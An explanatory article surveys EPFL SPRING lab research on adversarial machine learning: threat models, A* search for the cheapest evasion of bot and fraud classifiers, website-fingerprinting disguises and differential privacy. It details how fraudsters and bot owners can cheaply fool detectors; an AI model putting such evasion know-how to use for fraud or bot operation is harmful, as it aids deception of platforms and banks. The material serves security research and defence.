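# Security and privacy research on machine learning from EPFL's SPRING lab

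## What does the SPRING lab study, and what is a threat model?

SPRING (Security and Privacy Engineering) is a computer-science research group that Carmela Troncoso built at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, and now also leads at the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy in Bochum, Germany. The group works on protecting people whose data pass through digital systems. Part of its research concerns machine learning, in which a program derives its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Like security engineers, Troncoso and her colleagues ask who might attack the system or be harmed by it, what an attacker can do and what resources that takes, and whether a promised protection still holds when someone tries to defeat it. Security engineers record the answers in a threat model, which describes who the adversary is, what the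 adversary wants and knows, and what abilities and resources the adversary has.

### The group and its members

Troncoso came to machine learning from privacy engineering, which involves building systems that disclose no more about their users than the task requires. She received her doctorate from KU Leuven in Belgium in 2011. According to USENIX's *Carmela Troncoso, EPFL*, she spent four years as a technical lead at Gradiant, where she worked closely with industry, and two at the IMDEA Software Institute in Spain before moving to Lausanne. During the Covid-19 pandemic she was instrumental in designing decentralised contact-tracing protocols, as the Max Planck Society notes in *Four women join Max Planck science leadership*. SwissCovid, the Swiss contact-tracing app, used this kind of design.

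That app is part of the lab's work on building new protections. The University of Geneva's abstract for Troncoso's talk *Towards a privacy-preserving digital society* mentions two more such projects: cryptographic tools that let journalists share documents without endangering their sources, and protocols that let aid organisations use biometrics without harming the people they serve. The lab also tests existing protections. Troncoso's team found, for instance, that encrypting DNS, the system computers use to look up website addresses, falls far short of protecting users' privacy. Most of the group's machine-learning studies also test existing protections.

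A few researchers appear on several of those studies. Bogdan Kulynych completed his EPFL thesis, *Challenging the Assumptions* (2023), on privacy, bias and security in machine learning. He is a research scientist at Lausanne University Hospital, according to his website, *Bogdan Kulynych*, last updated in November 2025. Theresa Stadler completed her EPFL thesis, *On the fundamental limits of privacy-enhancing technologies* (2024), and stayed in the lab as a lecturer. She joined the Swiss Data Science Center in February 2026, according to the center's *Theresa Stadler*. Klim Kireev finished his thesis in 2025 and took a postdoctoral post in TU Berlin's *Research Group Machine Learning and Security* in March 2026. Rebekah Overdorf was a postdoctoral researcher at EPFL from 2018 to 2022 and has been a professor at a university in Bochum since March 2025, according to the university's announcement,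 *Rebekah Overdorf Ensures Security and Privacy on the Internet*. Seda Gürses, an outside co-author, is an associate professor at TU Delft in the Netherlands, according to Internet Policy Review's *Seda Gürses*.

Troncoso has been a Scientific Director at the Bochum institute since 1 March 2025, according to the Max Planck Society's *Professeur associé (EPF Lausanne) Carmela Troncoso, PhD*. The society's entry for the institute, *Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy (MPI-SP)*, lists SPRING as her department. The Lausanne lab is also still active. EPFL's staff page, *Carmela Troncoso*, lists five current doctoral students, and the SPRING Lab's *Semester Project and Thesis* (2026), updated on 13 August, describes student projects there. In one, a student tries to infer what someone asked a chatbot from the web traffic the question generates.

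### A threat model for a bot detector

*Evading Classifiers in Discrete Domains with Provable Optimality Guarantees* (Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues, 2018) describes a toy detector that a social network could use to find bots, which are accounts run by software. The detector uses two facts about an account, its age in days and the number of replies to its tweets. It is a classifier, a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, here "bot" and "not bot". It combines the two facts into a single score, f(x), and labels the account a bot when the score exceeds a decision threshold θ. The sigmoid function, σ(y) = 1/(1 + e^(−y)), converts scores into confidences between 0 and 1, so a score of 0 means 50% confidence that the account is a bot, and a score of 1.1 means about 75%. The network's engineers choose the threshold, and lowering it catches more bots but also flags more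 human users.

A threat model for this detector starts with the people it should protect, the network's users, who want to know whether they are dealing with a person. The adversary runs a bot and wants the detector to label it "not bot". Kulynych and colleagues distinguish two versions of that goal. A bot's owner may accept any score on the "not bot" side of the threshold, or may want the detector to give at least 75% confidence that the account is human. The second goal requires more changes to the account, but an owner might prefer it in case the network later adjusts its threshold.

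A threat model also specifies what the adversary knows about the model. An adversary with white-box access knows the model's parameters, so they can calculate any account's score on their own computer. An adversary with black-box access can only send in inputs and observe the outputs. In the black-box setting of Kulynych and colleagues, those outputs include the score itself, though a real social network might reveal only whether it had suspended the account. For the bot detector, they assume white-box access, following the usual practice of planning for the worst case. A defence that withstands an adversary who knows everything about the model also withstands one who knows less, provided both can take the same actions and spend the same amount.

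An adversary's capabilities are what it can do. In the toy example, the owner can raise or lower either number by one, any number of times, and a sequence of these steps turns the original account into an altered one. An account with two and a half replies cannot exist, so no sequence leads there. The budget limits how much the owner can spend on these steps. Each step here costs one unit, so making the account look three days older costs three. This spending, in money or effort, is called adversarial cost.

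If the owner succeeds, the altered account is an adversarial example, an input that somebody has deliberately changed so that a model misclassifies it. Much of the research on such inputs deals with image recognition, where the change has to be small because a photograph of a cat that is altered enough no longer shows a cat, and the classifier is then right to change its answer. Changes to a bot's profile don't have to be small, because the account remains a bot however much its owner rewrites it.

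Any claim that the detector is secure depends on these assumptions. Suppose that the owner can simply buy a ten-year-old account. A model that assigns a cost of one unit per day of age would put that change at about 3,650 units and make the detector look far safer than it is. The network's engineers also can't find out exactly what their adversaries pay. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, argue that a defender can work with a lower bound instead. If a system holds against an adversary who pays the low estimate, it also holds against everyone who pays more. To set the bound low enough, however, the defender still has to think of the account market before the adversary does.

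### Distance and cost

Most research on adversarial examples has measured the size of a change by mathematical distance. The usual choice is an Lp norm, a family of distances with one member for each value of p. For an original input x and a changed input x′ the formula is

‖x′ − x‖ₚ = (Σ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ|^p)^(1/p),

where the sum runs over all the numbers that make up the input. Let the bot's owner add 3 days and 4 replies. The L1 distance adds the changes and gives 7. The L2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, √(9 + 16) = 5. The L∞ distance keeps only the largest single change, 4. A researcher who wants to study small changes to images picks one of these norms and a limit, and counts as an attack only what stays within the limit. The limit stands in for the idea that a person looking at the image would not notice the difference.

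This works tolerably for images because every number in an image describes the same kind of thing, the colour of a pixel. It works much less well for tabular data, where each record has named fields of different kinds, such as the amount of a payment, the device that sent it and the age of the account. Kireev and colleagues consider a fraudster who wants to get a payment past a bank's fraud detector, starting from a $200 transaction sent from an Android phone. They ask whether raising the amount to $201 is imperceptible, and whether switching from Android to iPhone is. Neither question has a good answer, and the fraudster has little reason to care about either and would prefer to get a $2,000 transaction through.

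In the bot data, the distance between two sets of digits does not track the effort of changing a feature, which is what limits the bot's owner. For their full experiment, Kulynych and colleagues sort each numerical feature into 20 ranges and represent it as 20 digits, with a 1 for the range that applies and a 0 everywhere else. Moving a feature up by one range changes one digit from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, so the L1 distance is 2, the L2 distance √2 and the L∞ distance 1. Moving it by ten ranges gives the same three distances, although the owner has to take ten steps.

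Kireev and colleagues therefore replace the limit on distance with a limit on spending. They require c(x, x′) ≤ B, where c is the cost of turning x into x′ and B is the fraudster's budget, in place of the image researcher's ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ r for some radius r. The cost can be in dollars. It can differ between raising a value and lowering it, and it can cover fields, such as device type, that have no natural numerical distance. The fraudster has black-box access and may make any change that is possible in the domain; a payment, for example, must have a positive amount. The thing to protect is now money. This model is more realistic, but somebody has to supply the cost function, although Kireev and colleagues point out that a limit on distance needs the same kind of expert judgement.

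### An adversary who only reads

The bot's owner and the fraudster both tamper with a model's input, but the adversary in *Synthetic Data* (Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso, 2020) doesn't tamper with anything. A hospital or statistics office wants to share records about people, but instead publishes synthetic data, which are artificial records sampled from a generative model trained on the real ones. The adversary is anyone who receives the published file. One goal is membership inference, deciding whether a given person's record was among the originals. If the originals come from patients with a particular disease, learning that someone's record was included reveals their diagnosis.

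This adversary knows less about the model than a black-box attacker does. The adversary has one published dataset and some background information, but cannot inspect or query the generative model. Stadler and colleagues chose this restriction because data holders usually publish a single synthetic dataset and do not release the model. Their threat model also sets no dollar budget for the adversary. They measure how much better the adversary guesses when the target's record is in the data, both on average and for individual records, because people with unusual records are often the easiest to find.

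The best-known guarantee against such a reader is differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced in 2006. Let M be a randomised procedure that takes a dataset and produces an output, for example a table, a trained model or a synthetic dataset. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one person's record. M satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

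P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S].

No result becomes more than e^ε times as likely because one person's record is in the data. Smaller values of epsilon (ε) give a stricter guarantee. At ε = 0 the output could not depend on anybody's record and would be useless. The factor is about 1.11 at ε = 0.1, 2.72 at ε = 1, and roughly 22,000 at ε = 10. A reader who initially thinks a person is equally likely to be in the data or not can, after seeing the output, be at most about 52% sure that the person is in it when ε is 0.1, 73% when it is 1, and 99.995% when it is 10. At ε = 10 the formula rules out almost nothing, although a real attacker may learn much less than the formula allows.

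A hospital can publish its number of diabetes patients and meet the definition by adding random noise to the count. One patient changes the count by at most 1, so it is enough to draw the noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε, which is symmetric with a sharp peak at zero. At ε = 1 the published number is typically off by one or two patients, and at ε = 0.1 by about ten. Private model training applies the same principle by adding noise during training. Many of these training methods satisfy a slightly weaker definition, which lets the left-hand side of the inequality exceed the original bound by at most a small number δ.

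Differential privacy is unusual in needing hardly any assumptions about the adversary. Its guarantee holds whatever the adversary already knows and however much computing power they have. But the guarantee is narrower than the name suggests, because it only limits what the adversary can learn from one person's participation. If a study shows that smokers get lung cancer, an insurer still learns something about every smoker, including those who took no part. Stadler and colleagues add that formal guarantees are often hard to interpret and to compare with older ways of anonymising data, so they run attacks against differentially private synthetic data as well.

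### When the operator is the adversary

In the examples so far, the system's operator either needed protection or was responsible for providing it. In the second half of their 2018 study, on website fingerprinting, Kulynych and colleagues treat the classifier's operator as the adversary. An eavesdropper on a network cannot read encrypted traffic but can observe its pattern, and a classifier trained on such patterns can guess which website a person is visiting. The classifier therefore threatens the privacy of the user's browsing history. To protect it, the user, or a privacy tool acting for them, alters the traffic until the classifier guesses wrongly. The altered traffic is an adversarial example in the same technical sense as the disguised bot.

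Overdorf, Kulynych, Troncoso and Gürses extended the reversal in *Protective Optimization Technologies* (2020), named after tools that let affected people reduce a system's harm by changing its inputs or surroundings, without the operator's help. A system can be a threat in this sense while doing exactly what its operator wants, which would count as success in alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. Adversarial cost can be calculated the same way whether the system is under attack or is itself the threat, but a high minimum cost of fooling a classifier helps a network hunting bots and hurts somebody trying to keep their browsing private.

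## How can an attacker find the cheapest change that fools a classifier?

The minimal adversarial cost of an input is the least an attacker must spend to change a classifier's decision on it. It is a natural measure of security because an attacker with a smaller budget cannot succeed. Calculating it is harder than finding a change that works, because it also requires showing that every cheaper change fails. Kulynych and colleagues treat evasion as a shortest-path problem, the kind a navigation program solves to find the quickest route. Under certain conditions, their method guarantees that the change it finds is the cheapest.

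### Evasion as a shortest path

Attacks on image classifiers usually follow the gradient, which gives the direction of tiny pixel changes that would move the classifier's score fastest. Gradients are less reliable when features jump between separate values. *EvA* (2025), a study of attacks on classifiers for network data, gives two reasons. A gradient describes the effect of infinitesimal changes, so switching a value from 0 to 1 can have the opposite effect from the one it predicts. It also treats each change separately, although two changes together can move the score in the opposite direction from either one alone.

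Attacks designed for continuous data can also produce impossible records. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026), an attack without constraints put values as high as 247,739 into a categorical field called "State". Researchers can filter out such records afterwards, but *FraudBench* (2026), a benchmark for financial risk models, warns that if few altered records remain, the model may not be any more robust, because the attack may simply be bad at producing valid records.

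Kulynych and colleagues build the constraints in from the start. Their transformation graph has a node for every input the attacker can produce and an edge for every single change the attacker can make. The weight of an edge is the cost of that change. A series of changes is a path through the graph, and its cost is the sum of the weights along it. If C(x, x′) is the cost of the cheapest path from the original input x to an altered input x′, the minimal adversarial cost is

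m(x) = min C(x, x′),

where the minimum runs over every x′ that the attacker can reach from x and that meets the attacker's goal. Impossible inputs have no node, so the search never considers them. Edges have a direction, which means that raising a value can cost more than lowering it, or can be the only option.

The graph does not depend on the classifier, so a defender can build it once and use it to compare several models. Kulynych and colleagues also show that most earlier attacks on text and malware classifiers amount to searches through such a graph. Nearly all of them are greedy, meaning that they take whichever change looks best at each step, with no guarantee that the result is the cheapest.

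### How A* search finds the minimum

Uniform-cost search is the simplest method that proves its solution is the cheapest. It examines nodes in order of their cost from the start and stops at the first one that meets the goal, which must be the cheapest solution because every cheaper node has already failed. The search is difficult because there are so many nodes. The full bot detector has at least ten numerical features with 20 ranges each, which already allows about ten trillion combinations.

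A* search, which dates from 1968, saves work by estimating how far each node is from the goal. For each node v, it adds g(v), the cost of reaching v from the start, to h(v), an estimate of the remaining cost, and examines the node with the smallest total next. The function h is called the heuristic. If h never exceeds the true remaining cost, it is admissible, and A* is certain to return a lowest-cost path. The search stops only when the node with the smallest total meets the goal. Every other node waiting to be examined has a total at least as large, and an admissible heuristic never overestimates the remaining cost, so none of those nodes can lead to a lower-cost solution.

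For a linear classifier, with score f(x) = w·x + b and its threshold at zero, Kulynych and colleagues get such a heuristic by ignoring the graph. They suppose that the attacker can change every feature by any fraction of a unit. The cheapest way to the decision boundary then costs

h(x) = |f(x)| / D,

where D is the dual norm of the weights w, a measure of their size that depends on how the attacker's costs are calculated. If costs follow the L1 distance, D is the largest weight, ignoring signs. If they follow L2, D is the L2 norm of the weights, and if they follow L∞, it is the sum of their absolute values. The L1 case is easy to see. A unit spent on one feature moves the score by that feature's weight, so no unit can move it by more than the largest weight. Once a node meets the goal, its heuristic is 0.

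The proof that h never overestimates takes two steps. An attacker who can make fractional changes has all the real attacker's options and more, so h(x) is at most the direct distance from x to any successful x′ in the graph. By the triangle inequality, a route through intermediate points is never shorter than the direct one, so that distance is at most the cost of the path:

h(x) ≤ ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ C(x, x′).

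The second step requires each edge's cost to be at least the distance between the two nodes it connects. Kulynych and colleagues set the cost equal to the distance. The distance can be a weighted norm, which makes some features cost more to change than others.

Suppose a website trusts an account when f = 2a + b − 5 is above 0, where a is the number of reviews the account has posted and b the number of photos. A new account starts at (0, 0) with a score of −5. Its owner can add or delete one item at a time, and each change counts as 1. The largest weight is 2, so the heuristic gives an estimate of 5/2 = 2.5. The true minimum is 3, since three reviews bring the score to 1. Two reviews and a photo bring it only to 0, which is not enough.

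A* begins with the neighbours of (0, 0). The node (1, 0) has cost 1 and heuristic 1.5, for a total of 2.5, and (0, 1) has cost 1 and heuristic 2, for a total of 3. The search examines (1, 0) first, then (2, 0), whose total is also 2.5. From there it reaches (3, 0), which has a total of 3 and meets the goal. Every other node in the queue has a total of at least 3, so none can lead to a lower-cost solution. If A* breaks ties in favour of a node that meets the goal, it examines three nodes before finishing, while uniform-cost search must examine all six that cost 2 or less.

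A single overestimate can make the search miss the cheapest solution. If the heuristic gave 5 at (2, 0), where the true remaining cost is 1, that node's total would rise to 7, and the search would return a solution of cost 4, such as two reviews and two photos, before exploring that node further. This matters in practice because neural networks trained to supply the estimates regularly overestimate, according to *Learning Empirically Admissible Neural Heuristics for Combinatorial Search* (2026).

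Even with a sound heuristic, A* can be slow. Kulynych and colleagues speed it up by multiplying h by a number ε greater than 1 (unrelated to the ε of differential privacy), so that the search favors nodes that look close to the goal. TheNode it ends on may not have the minimal cost, but its cost is at most ε times the minimum. This is because, until the search finishes, the queue always contains a node on the cheapest path whose total, g + εh, is within that bound, and A* never accepts a solution that costs more than that total. In the website example, ε = 2 allows a solution with a cost of 6, although the search still finds the one with a cost of 3.

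### Attacking a Twitter-bot detector

For their first experiment, Kulynych and colleagues used 1,289 Twitter accounts with fewer than 1,000 followers, from a dataset collected in April 2016 in which people had labelled each account as bot or human. They trained a logistic regression detector on 1,160 accounts and tested it on the other 129. It classified 88% of the test accounts correctly, against a baseline of 65%. The heuristic above is exact for this detector because logistic regression is a linear model. They then attacked the detector using the 41 test accounts it had labelled as bots. Each change to an account moved a numerical feature into the next range, or added or removed one of six types of app used for posting tweets.

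On average, 2.2 changes were enough to make the detector label a bot as human, and 3.9 were enough to reach 75% confidence. The detector initially gave one bot a 12% probability of being human, which rose to 54% after the bot dropped one type of app and moved its number of favourites up one range. An accurate detector can evidently be easy to fool if the attacker knows its weights. But the number of changes is only a rough measure of the attacker's work, because some ranges are much wider than others.

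Kulynych and colleagues compared the size of these smallest changes with the usual measure of robustness, the distance to the boundary when fractional changes are allowed. The true minimum was up to 26 times higher in the basic attack and up to 486 times higher in the 75% attack. The gap arises because a bot just over the threshold may need only a tiny fractional change, but its owner has to make at least one whole change. The usual measure is therefore safe, but it can greatly understate a detector's robustness. The averages suggest a much smaller typical gap in the basic attack. The fractional estimate averages 2.18 on this dataset, while 2.2 whole changes at an L1 distance of 2 each come to 4.4.

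A* examined up to 32 times fewer nodes than uniform-cost search, but the reduction depended on the norm. With L1 costs, the average heuristic of 2.18 was slightly larger than the cost of one change. With L∞ costs, a change cost 1 and the heuristic averaged 0.059, too little to separate promising nodes from the rest, so the search took about as long as uniform-cost search. This fits the general rule in *Learning Admissible Heuristics for A\** (2025) that, among heuristics that never overestimate, those with higher values guide the search better. Multiplying the heuristic by 5 cut the running time by a factor of about 1,000. The weighted searches still found the minimum cost every time in the basic attack, and exceeded it by at most 20% in the 75% attack.

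A greedy search that kept only the best node at each step did about as well, but it doesn't guarantee that the change it finds is the cheapest. Kireev and colleagues later compared their own greedy search with the exact minimum on other tabular models. The median cost equaled the minimum and the mean was 1.8 times as high, but for a few inputs the greedy search found changes that cost more than 100 times the minimum. A defender who relied on it would overestimate the cost of attacking those inputs by the same factor.

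In the attacks so far, the bot's owner knows the detector's weights. To see whether the attacks work without that knowledge, Kulynych and colleagues tested the altered accounts on four other models trained on the same data.

| Model | Accuracy | Basic evasions that also worked | 75% evasions that also worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger neural network (2,000 and 500 neurons) | 80% | 49% | 84% |
| Smaller neural network (20 and 10 neurons) | 83% | 38% | 95% |
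| Gradient-boosted decision trees | 87% | 74% | 95% |
| Support vector machine with a curved boundary | 88% | 73% | 100% |

Kulynych and colleagues suspect that the cheapest change often exploits a quirk of one model, whereas an account altered enough to reach 75% confidence starts to resemble the human accounts in the training data. This explanation is plausible, but each percentage is based on at most 41 accounts. The results suggest that a bot's owner who cannot see the detector's weights would do better with a slightly more costly change than the cheapest one.

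The last part of the experiment priced the changes in dollars. Online services at the time charged about $2 to write a tweet or reply and $0.025 for a like or retweet. Kulynych and colleagues let a bot's owner only buy tweets, replies, likes and retweets, never remove them. Under these limits, 70% of the bots could pass as human, at costs ranging from $0.02 to $281.6 and averaging $35.7. Only 19%, about eight accounts, could pass as human with 75% confidence, at an average cost of $57.6. No sequence of purchases worked for the remaining bots, and bots that the detector identified with more than about 80% confidence could seldom escape detection.

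These amounts are lower bounds, because Kulynych and colleagues counted only the price of the smallest purchase needed to move a feature into its new range. The averages also exclude bots that could not evade detection. Even so, a social network can compare the price of evasion with what a bot earns, and see which purchases should stop counting in an account's favor.

### Hiding a website visit

In their second experiment, Kulynych and colleagues applied the graph to website fingerprinting, where the attacker is an eavesdropper who runs the classifier, and the user alters the input. The eavesdropper might be a censor checking whether a person is visiting a site on a blocklist. The person uses Tor, a network that hides its users' destinations by relaying encrypted traffic through several computers, but the eavesdropper can still count the packets going in each direction and see their order.

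The data were 18,004 recorded page visits. Half were to 90 websites censored in China, the United Kingdom or Saudi Arabia, and the rest were to 5,000 other popular sites. An existing classifier, a support vector machine, recognised visits to the censored sites with 97.8% accuracy. Its features were the number of packets in each direction and 100 points on a curve of the running packet count. Kulynych and colleagues then tried to disguise 577 visits that the classifier had flagged, which averaged 1,750 packets each.

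Removing packets would break the page, so they allowed only one kind of change, inserting a dummy packet, incoming or outgoing, between two existing ones. They measured the total change by the number of dummies added. This number does not match a distance between feature vectors because of how the classifier calculates its curve, so the heuristic from the bot experiment does not apply. Instead, they ran a greedy search that used only the classifier's score and chose the packet that lowered its confidence most.

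The search disguised all 577 visits, adding 12 packets on average, less than 1% of the traffic, and never more than 52. Kulynych and colleagues compared it with four older defences. Decoy Pages loads a second page in the background, BuFLO sends packets of fixed size at a constant rate, CS-BuFLO adjusts that rate to congestion, and WTF-PAD fills revealing gaps in the traffic. These defences added as many as 3,000 packets. All except BuFLO fooled the classifier in only 70% to 80% of cases, and some visits remained recognisable after hundreds of extra packets.

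The comparison favours the graph search, which could query the eavesdropper's classifier without limit and tailor each disguise to it, while the older defences have to work without that access. The search also had the complete recording of each visit, whereas a browser must decide on dummy packets while the page is loading and needs the server's help to send and discard them. The 12 packets are best read as a benchmark showing that the older defences add far more dummy traffic than is needed to fool this classifier, rather than as proof of a finished privacy tool. Because the search was greedy, the true minimum could be lower still.

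Deep neural networks were already the strongest fingerprinting classifiers in 2018, but Kulynych and colleagues did not test the disguises on them because their dataset was too small to train one. They expected the disguises to carry over about as well as the evasions in the bot experiment. If so, the disguises would often fail, because they only had to cross the threshold, and bot evasions of that kind fooled the two neural networks just 38% and 49% of the time.

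Eavesdroppers have also adapted since then. *A Comprehensive Survey of Website Fingerprinting Attacks and Defenses in Tor* (2025) covers defences meant to work even when the eavesdropper trains a classifier on disguised traffic, a technique called adversarial training. *Local Order Matters* (2026) presents a neural network for recognising visits that a defence has altered, and the network is small enough to train on an ordinary processor.

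### When a lower bound is available

For a linear model, calculating the heuristic takes a single division. For a neural network, the distance to the decision boundary is hard to calculate, and without a lower bound on it, A* loses its advantage over uniform-cost search. Kulynych and colleagues replaced the curved boundary of a support vector machine with a straight approximation based on the gradient. This approximation can overestimate the distance, so the search is no longer guaranteed to find the minimum. In their test it still found the minimum every time, but calculating the gradients took so long that the search saved no time unless they multiplied the heuristic by more than 2.

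The smallest change that fools a classifier is easier to find for decision trees, which are common in fraud detection, than for state-of-the-art neural networks. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) notes that general-purpose solvers can usually find this change exactly for a tree, though it takes considerable computation, but cannot do so for those networks.

Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), who include members of another EPFL lab, derive lower bounds directly for discrete inputs in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*. They study text classifiers and an attacker who can insert, delete or replace single characters. They calculate how far one edit can move the classifier's score, then use the score's margin to find a number of edits that cannot change the decision. This is similar to dividing |f(x)| by the dual norm. On a dataset of news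 articles, their method verified that 38.80% of the classifications were correct and would survive any single edit, and 13.93% any two edits. The proof therefore holds for only a minority of texts and against a very limited attacker.

Another approach is to build a classifier that the attacker's changes cannot fool. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) starts from a list of changes that an attacker can make to a malicious program and looks for a detector whose verdict none of them can switch from "malicious" to "benign". It proves that every such detector is equivalent to one whose score moves in only one direction as the attacker applies the changes. In the transformation graph, no path from a detected program would then reach the goal, so there would be no minimal cost to calculate.

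Most attacks on tabular models don't prove that the change they find is the cheapest. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 53 papers containing 61 attacks. Of the attacks, 23 used no gradients, 19 used gradients, and most of the rest trained a generative model to produce altered records. The review describes the graph search of Kireev and colleagues as finding the cheapest path, but their main attack is greedy and only their comparison runs are exact.

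Evolutionary search, which repeatedly varies a population of candidate records and keeps the best, is now a leading alternative. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) calls one such method, MOEVA, the state of the art for search-based attacks that respect a domain's constraints. A related attack tries a fast gradient method first and uses MOEVA if the gradient method fails. *CaFA* (2025) also aims to keep the attacker's effort low, and keeps its records valid by using rules about which values can occur together in a database. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) uses gradients to look for the smallest L2 change and penalises changes that break a constraint.

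These methods scale to models for which an exact search is infeasible. A successful attack gives an upper bound on the minimal cost, which is enough to show that a model is weak, but a defender needs a lower bound to show that it is strong.

### When the graph is wrong

A proof of minimal cost covers only the changes in the graph. A missing change can make the calculated minimum too high, and an impossible one can make it too low. The graph is easy to draw for the toy detector but harder for malware. *REPLICANT* (2026), which trains a program to disguise malware, lists four conditions for a realistic change: an attacker must be able to make it in practice, the malware must still work, the result must look plausible to a person who inspects it, and the change must survive any cleaning of the file before classification. Whether a change meets the first condition depends on the attacker. *Certifiably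 robust malware detectors by design* points out that ready-made tools can add sections to a program, but removing some of its links to outside code requires the source code, which criminals who rent their malware may not have.

The bot experiment has similar weak points. Each edge in its graph changes one feature, but buying a tweet that nobody likes also lowers the account's average number of likes per tweet. Purchased likes help only if the social network counts them, and it may delete them first. The dollar version of the graph also left out the market in existing accounts, which Kireev and colleagues included five years later. A bot's owner who could buy an existing account might pay less than $35.7, or disguise a bot that could not be disguised in the 2018 experiment.

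## What limits an attacker of fraud and credit models?

A fraudster has to pay to disguise a payment and hopes to earn more than the disguise costs. Kireev and colleagues replace the limit on mathematical distance with a limit on the attacker's spending, which doesn't account for earnings. They also add a second kind of limit, which requires the attacker to make a minimum profit, and test attacks under both.

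### The case against imperceptibility

It is unclear what an unnoticeable change to a payment would be, as the switch from an Android phone to an iPhone showed. Distance also doesn't reflect differences in cost. With the encoding of ones and zeros used for the bot data, every switch between categories covers the same distance, so changing the device counts as much as changing the type of payment card. Yet the fraudster needs only software to change the device, and needs a card from a darknet market to change the card type.

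A fraudster may not need to make an attack look ordinary to a person. Checking every transaction by hand would cost too much, as *FraudBench* notes, so banks leave most of the screening to software. Where a human might still investigate, Kireev and colleagues suggest subtracting the risk from the attacker's gain. If investigators stop one in five frauds of $2,000, the expected gain from each attempt falls to $1,600. Making a fraud look ordinary is then worth some expense, but not every attack has to do it.

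A small distance doesn't guarantee that the record keeps its true class either. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant whose status changes from "employed" to "unemployed". This changes only one field, but the applicant is now a worse risk, and a lender would be right to refuse the loan. Kireev and colleagues don't require the true class to stay the same. They count an altered record as a threat if it is possible, the attacker can afford it, and it gets past the classifier. This makes sense for fraud, since a stolen card is still stolen whatever the other fields contain, but less sense for some loan applications. An applicant who takes a second job to raise their income may have become a better risk, so a model that now approves the loan has not necessarily made a mistake.

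The distance limit also treats every successful attack as equally bad. A bank loses ten times as much from a $2,000 fraud as from a $200 one, and a fraudster will spend more to get the larger one through.

### A budget or a minimum profit

The first replacement, the cost-bounded objective, is the spending limit introduced earlier:

c(x, x′) ≤ B.

The budget B is the same for every record.

The second is the utility-bounded objective. Adversarial utility is the gain from a successful attack minus its cost, and the attacker goes ahead only if it reaches some minimum τ:

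g(x′) − c(x, x′) ≥ τ.

At τ = 0 the attacker accepts any attack that at least breaks even. Kireev and colleagues usually assume that the attacker cannot change the gain by altering the record, so that g(x′) = g(x). The condition then becomes

c(x, x′) ≤ g(x) − τ.

Everything on the right is known before the attack begins, so the minimum profit works like a separate budget for each record, larger when there is more to steal.

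Suppose disguising a $200 fraud costs $150 and disguising a $2,000 fraud costs $400. An attacker with a fixed budget of $300 can carry out the first, for a profit of $50, but not the second, which would make a profit of $1,600. If the attacker is instead willing to spend up to the value of each fraud, the budgets are $200 and $2,000, and both attacks go ahead. If the attacker wants a profit of at least $100 from each attack, the budgets fall to $100 and $1,900, and only the larger fraud goes ahead.

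Raising the fixed budget to $400 would allow both frauds, but it would also let the attacker spend $400 to steal $200. A defender who plans for a single budget can therefore worry about unprofitable attacks and miss the most profitable ones. In preliminary experiments, Kireev and colleagues also tested an attacker who maximises profit within a fixed budget, and the results differed only marginally from those with the budget alone.

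### The Universal Greedy attack

To find attacks under either limit, Kireev and colleagues adapt the graph search from the 2018 bot study. Two records are neighbours if they differ in one field, so a single step can change a payment's device type to any other. For continuous fields, the search considers only values on a grid. A coarser grid makes the search faster but may miss a cheaper attack. The total cost is the sum of the costs of changing each field.

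Their attack, called Universal Greedy, looks at all the neighbours t of the current record v and chooses the one with the highest value of

(f(t) − f(v)) / c(v, t),

where f is the model's score for the class the attacker wants. The attack thus buys the largest rise in the score per dollar. It repeats this step until the classifier changes its decision or no affordable change remains.

In the payment experiment, changing the device type costs $0.10, changing the email domain $0.20 and changing the type of payment card $20. Suppose these changes raise the score for "legitimate" by 0.05, 0.06 and 0.40. The score then rises by 0.5, 0.3 and 0.02 per dollar, so the attack changes the device type first, even though changing the card type would have the largest effect. It changes the card type only if the cheaper changes are not enough.

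In the earlier comparison with exact search, the attack usually found the minimum cost but occasionally spent more than 100 times as much. On TabNet, a neural network for tabular data, its average cost was only 1.03 times the minimum. An extreme case can easily arise with the payment prices. If a new email domain alone would have been enough but the attack changes all three fields, it spends $20.30 instead of $0.20, or 101.5 times as much.

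On the payment data, an attacker with a budget had about the same success rate when keeping the best 10 or 100 candidates at each step as when keeping one, and the wider search took longer. Three other ways of ranking the candidates also did no better on the payment data. On the bot data, one of them did slightly better under a $1,000 budget, at 80.4% against 80.2%.

### Tests on bots, payments and loans

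Kireev and colleagues used three datasets. TwitterBot has more than 3,400 accounts, some run by people and some by software. IEEE-CIS has about 600,000 payments, some of them fraudulent, and HomeCredit has records of about 300,000 loan applicants. The models were logistic regression, gradient-boosted decision trees and TabNet, none of them trained to resist attack. The success rates below are averages over the three models and cover only records that the model classified correctly before the attack.

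| Dataset | Smaller budget | Larger budget | Break-even limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS payments | 45.3% ($10) | 56.6% ($30) | 56.2% |
| TwitterBot accounts | 80.2% ($1,000) | 85.4% ($10,000) | 21.6% |

The result for the $10 budget is worse for the bank than it looks, because the attacker spends at most 30 cents. A new card costs $20, so the attacker can change only the device and the email domain. Those changes were enough to reverse the models' decisions on 45% of the payments. Raising the budget to $30 lets the attacker change the card too, but increases the success rate by only about 11 percentage points. The study also reports a success rate of 68.2% with no budget limit, which is hard to explain, because $20.30 already buys every change the attacker can make. The wider searches without a limit reached only about 56%.

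The success rate of attacks on the bot detector fell from about 80% to 22% when the attacks had to break even. This calculation subtracted the attack's cost in dollars from the account's number of followers, which treats each follower as worth one dollar. The 22% would be lower if followers were worth less than that to the bot's owner, and higher if they were worth more.

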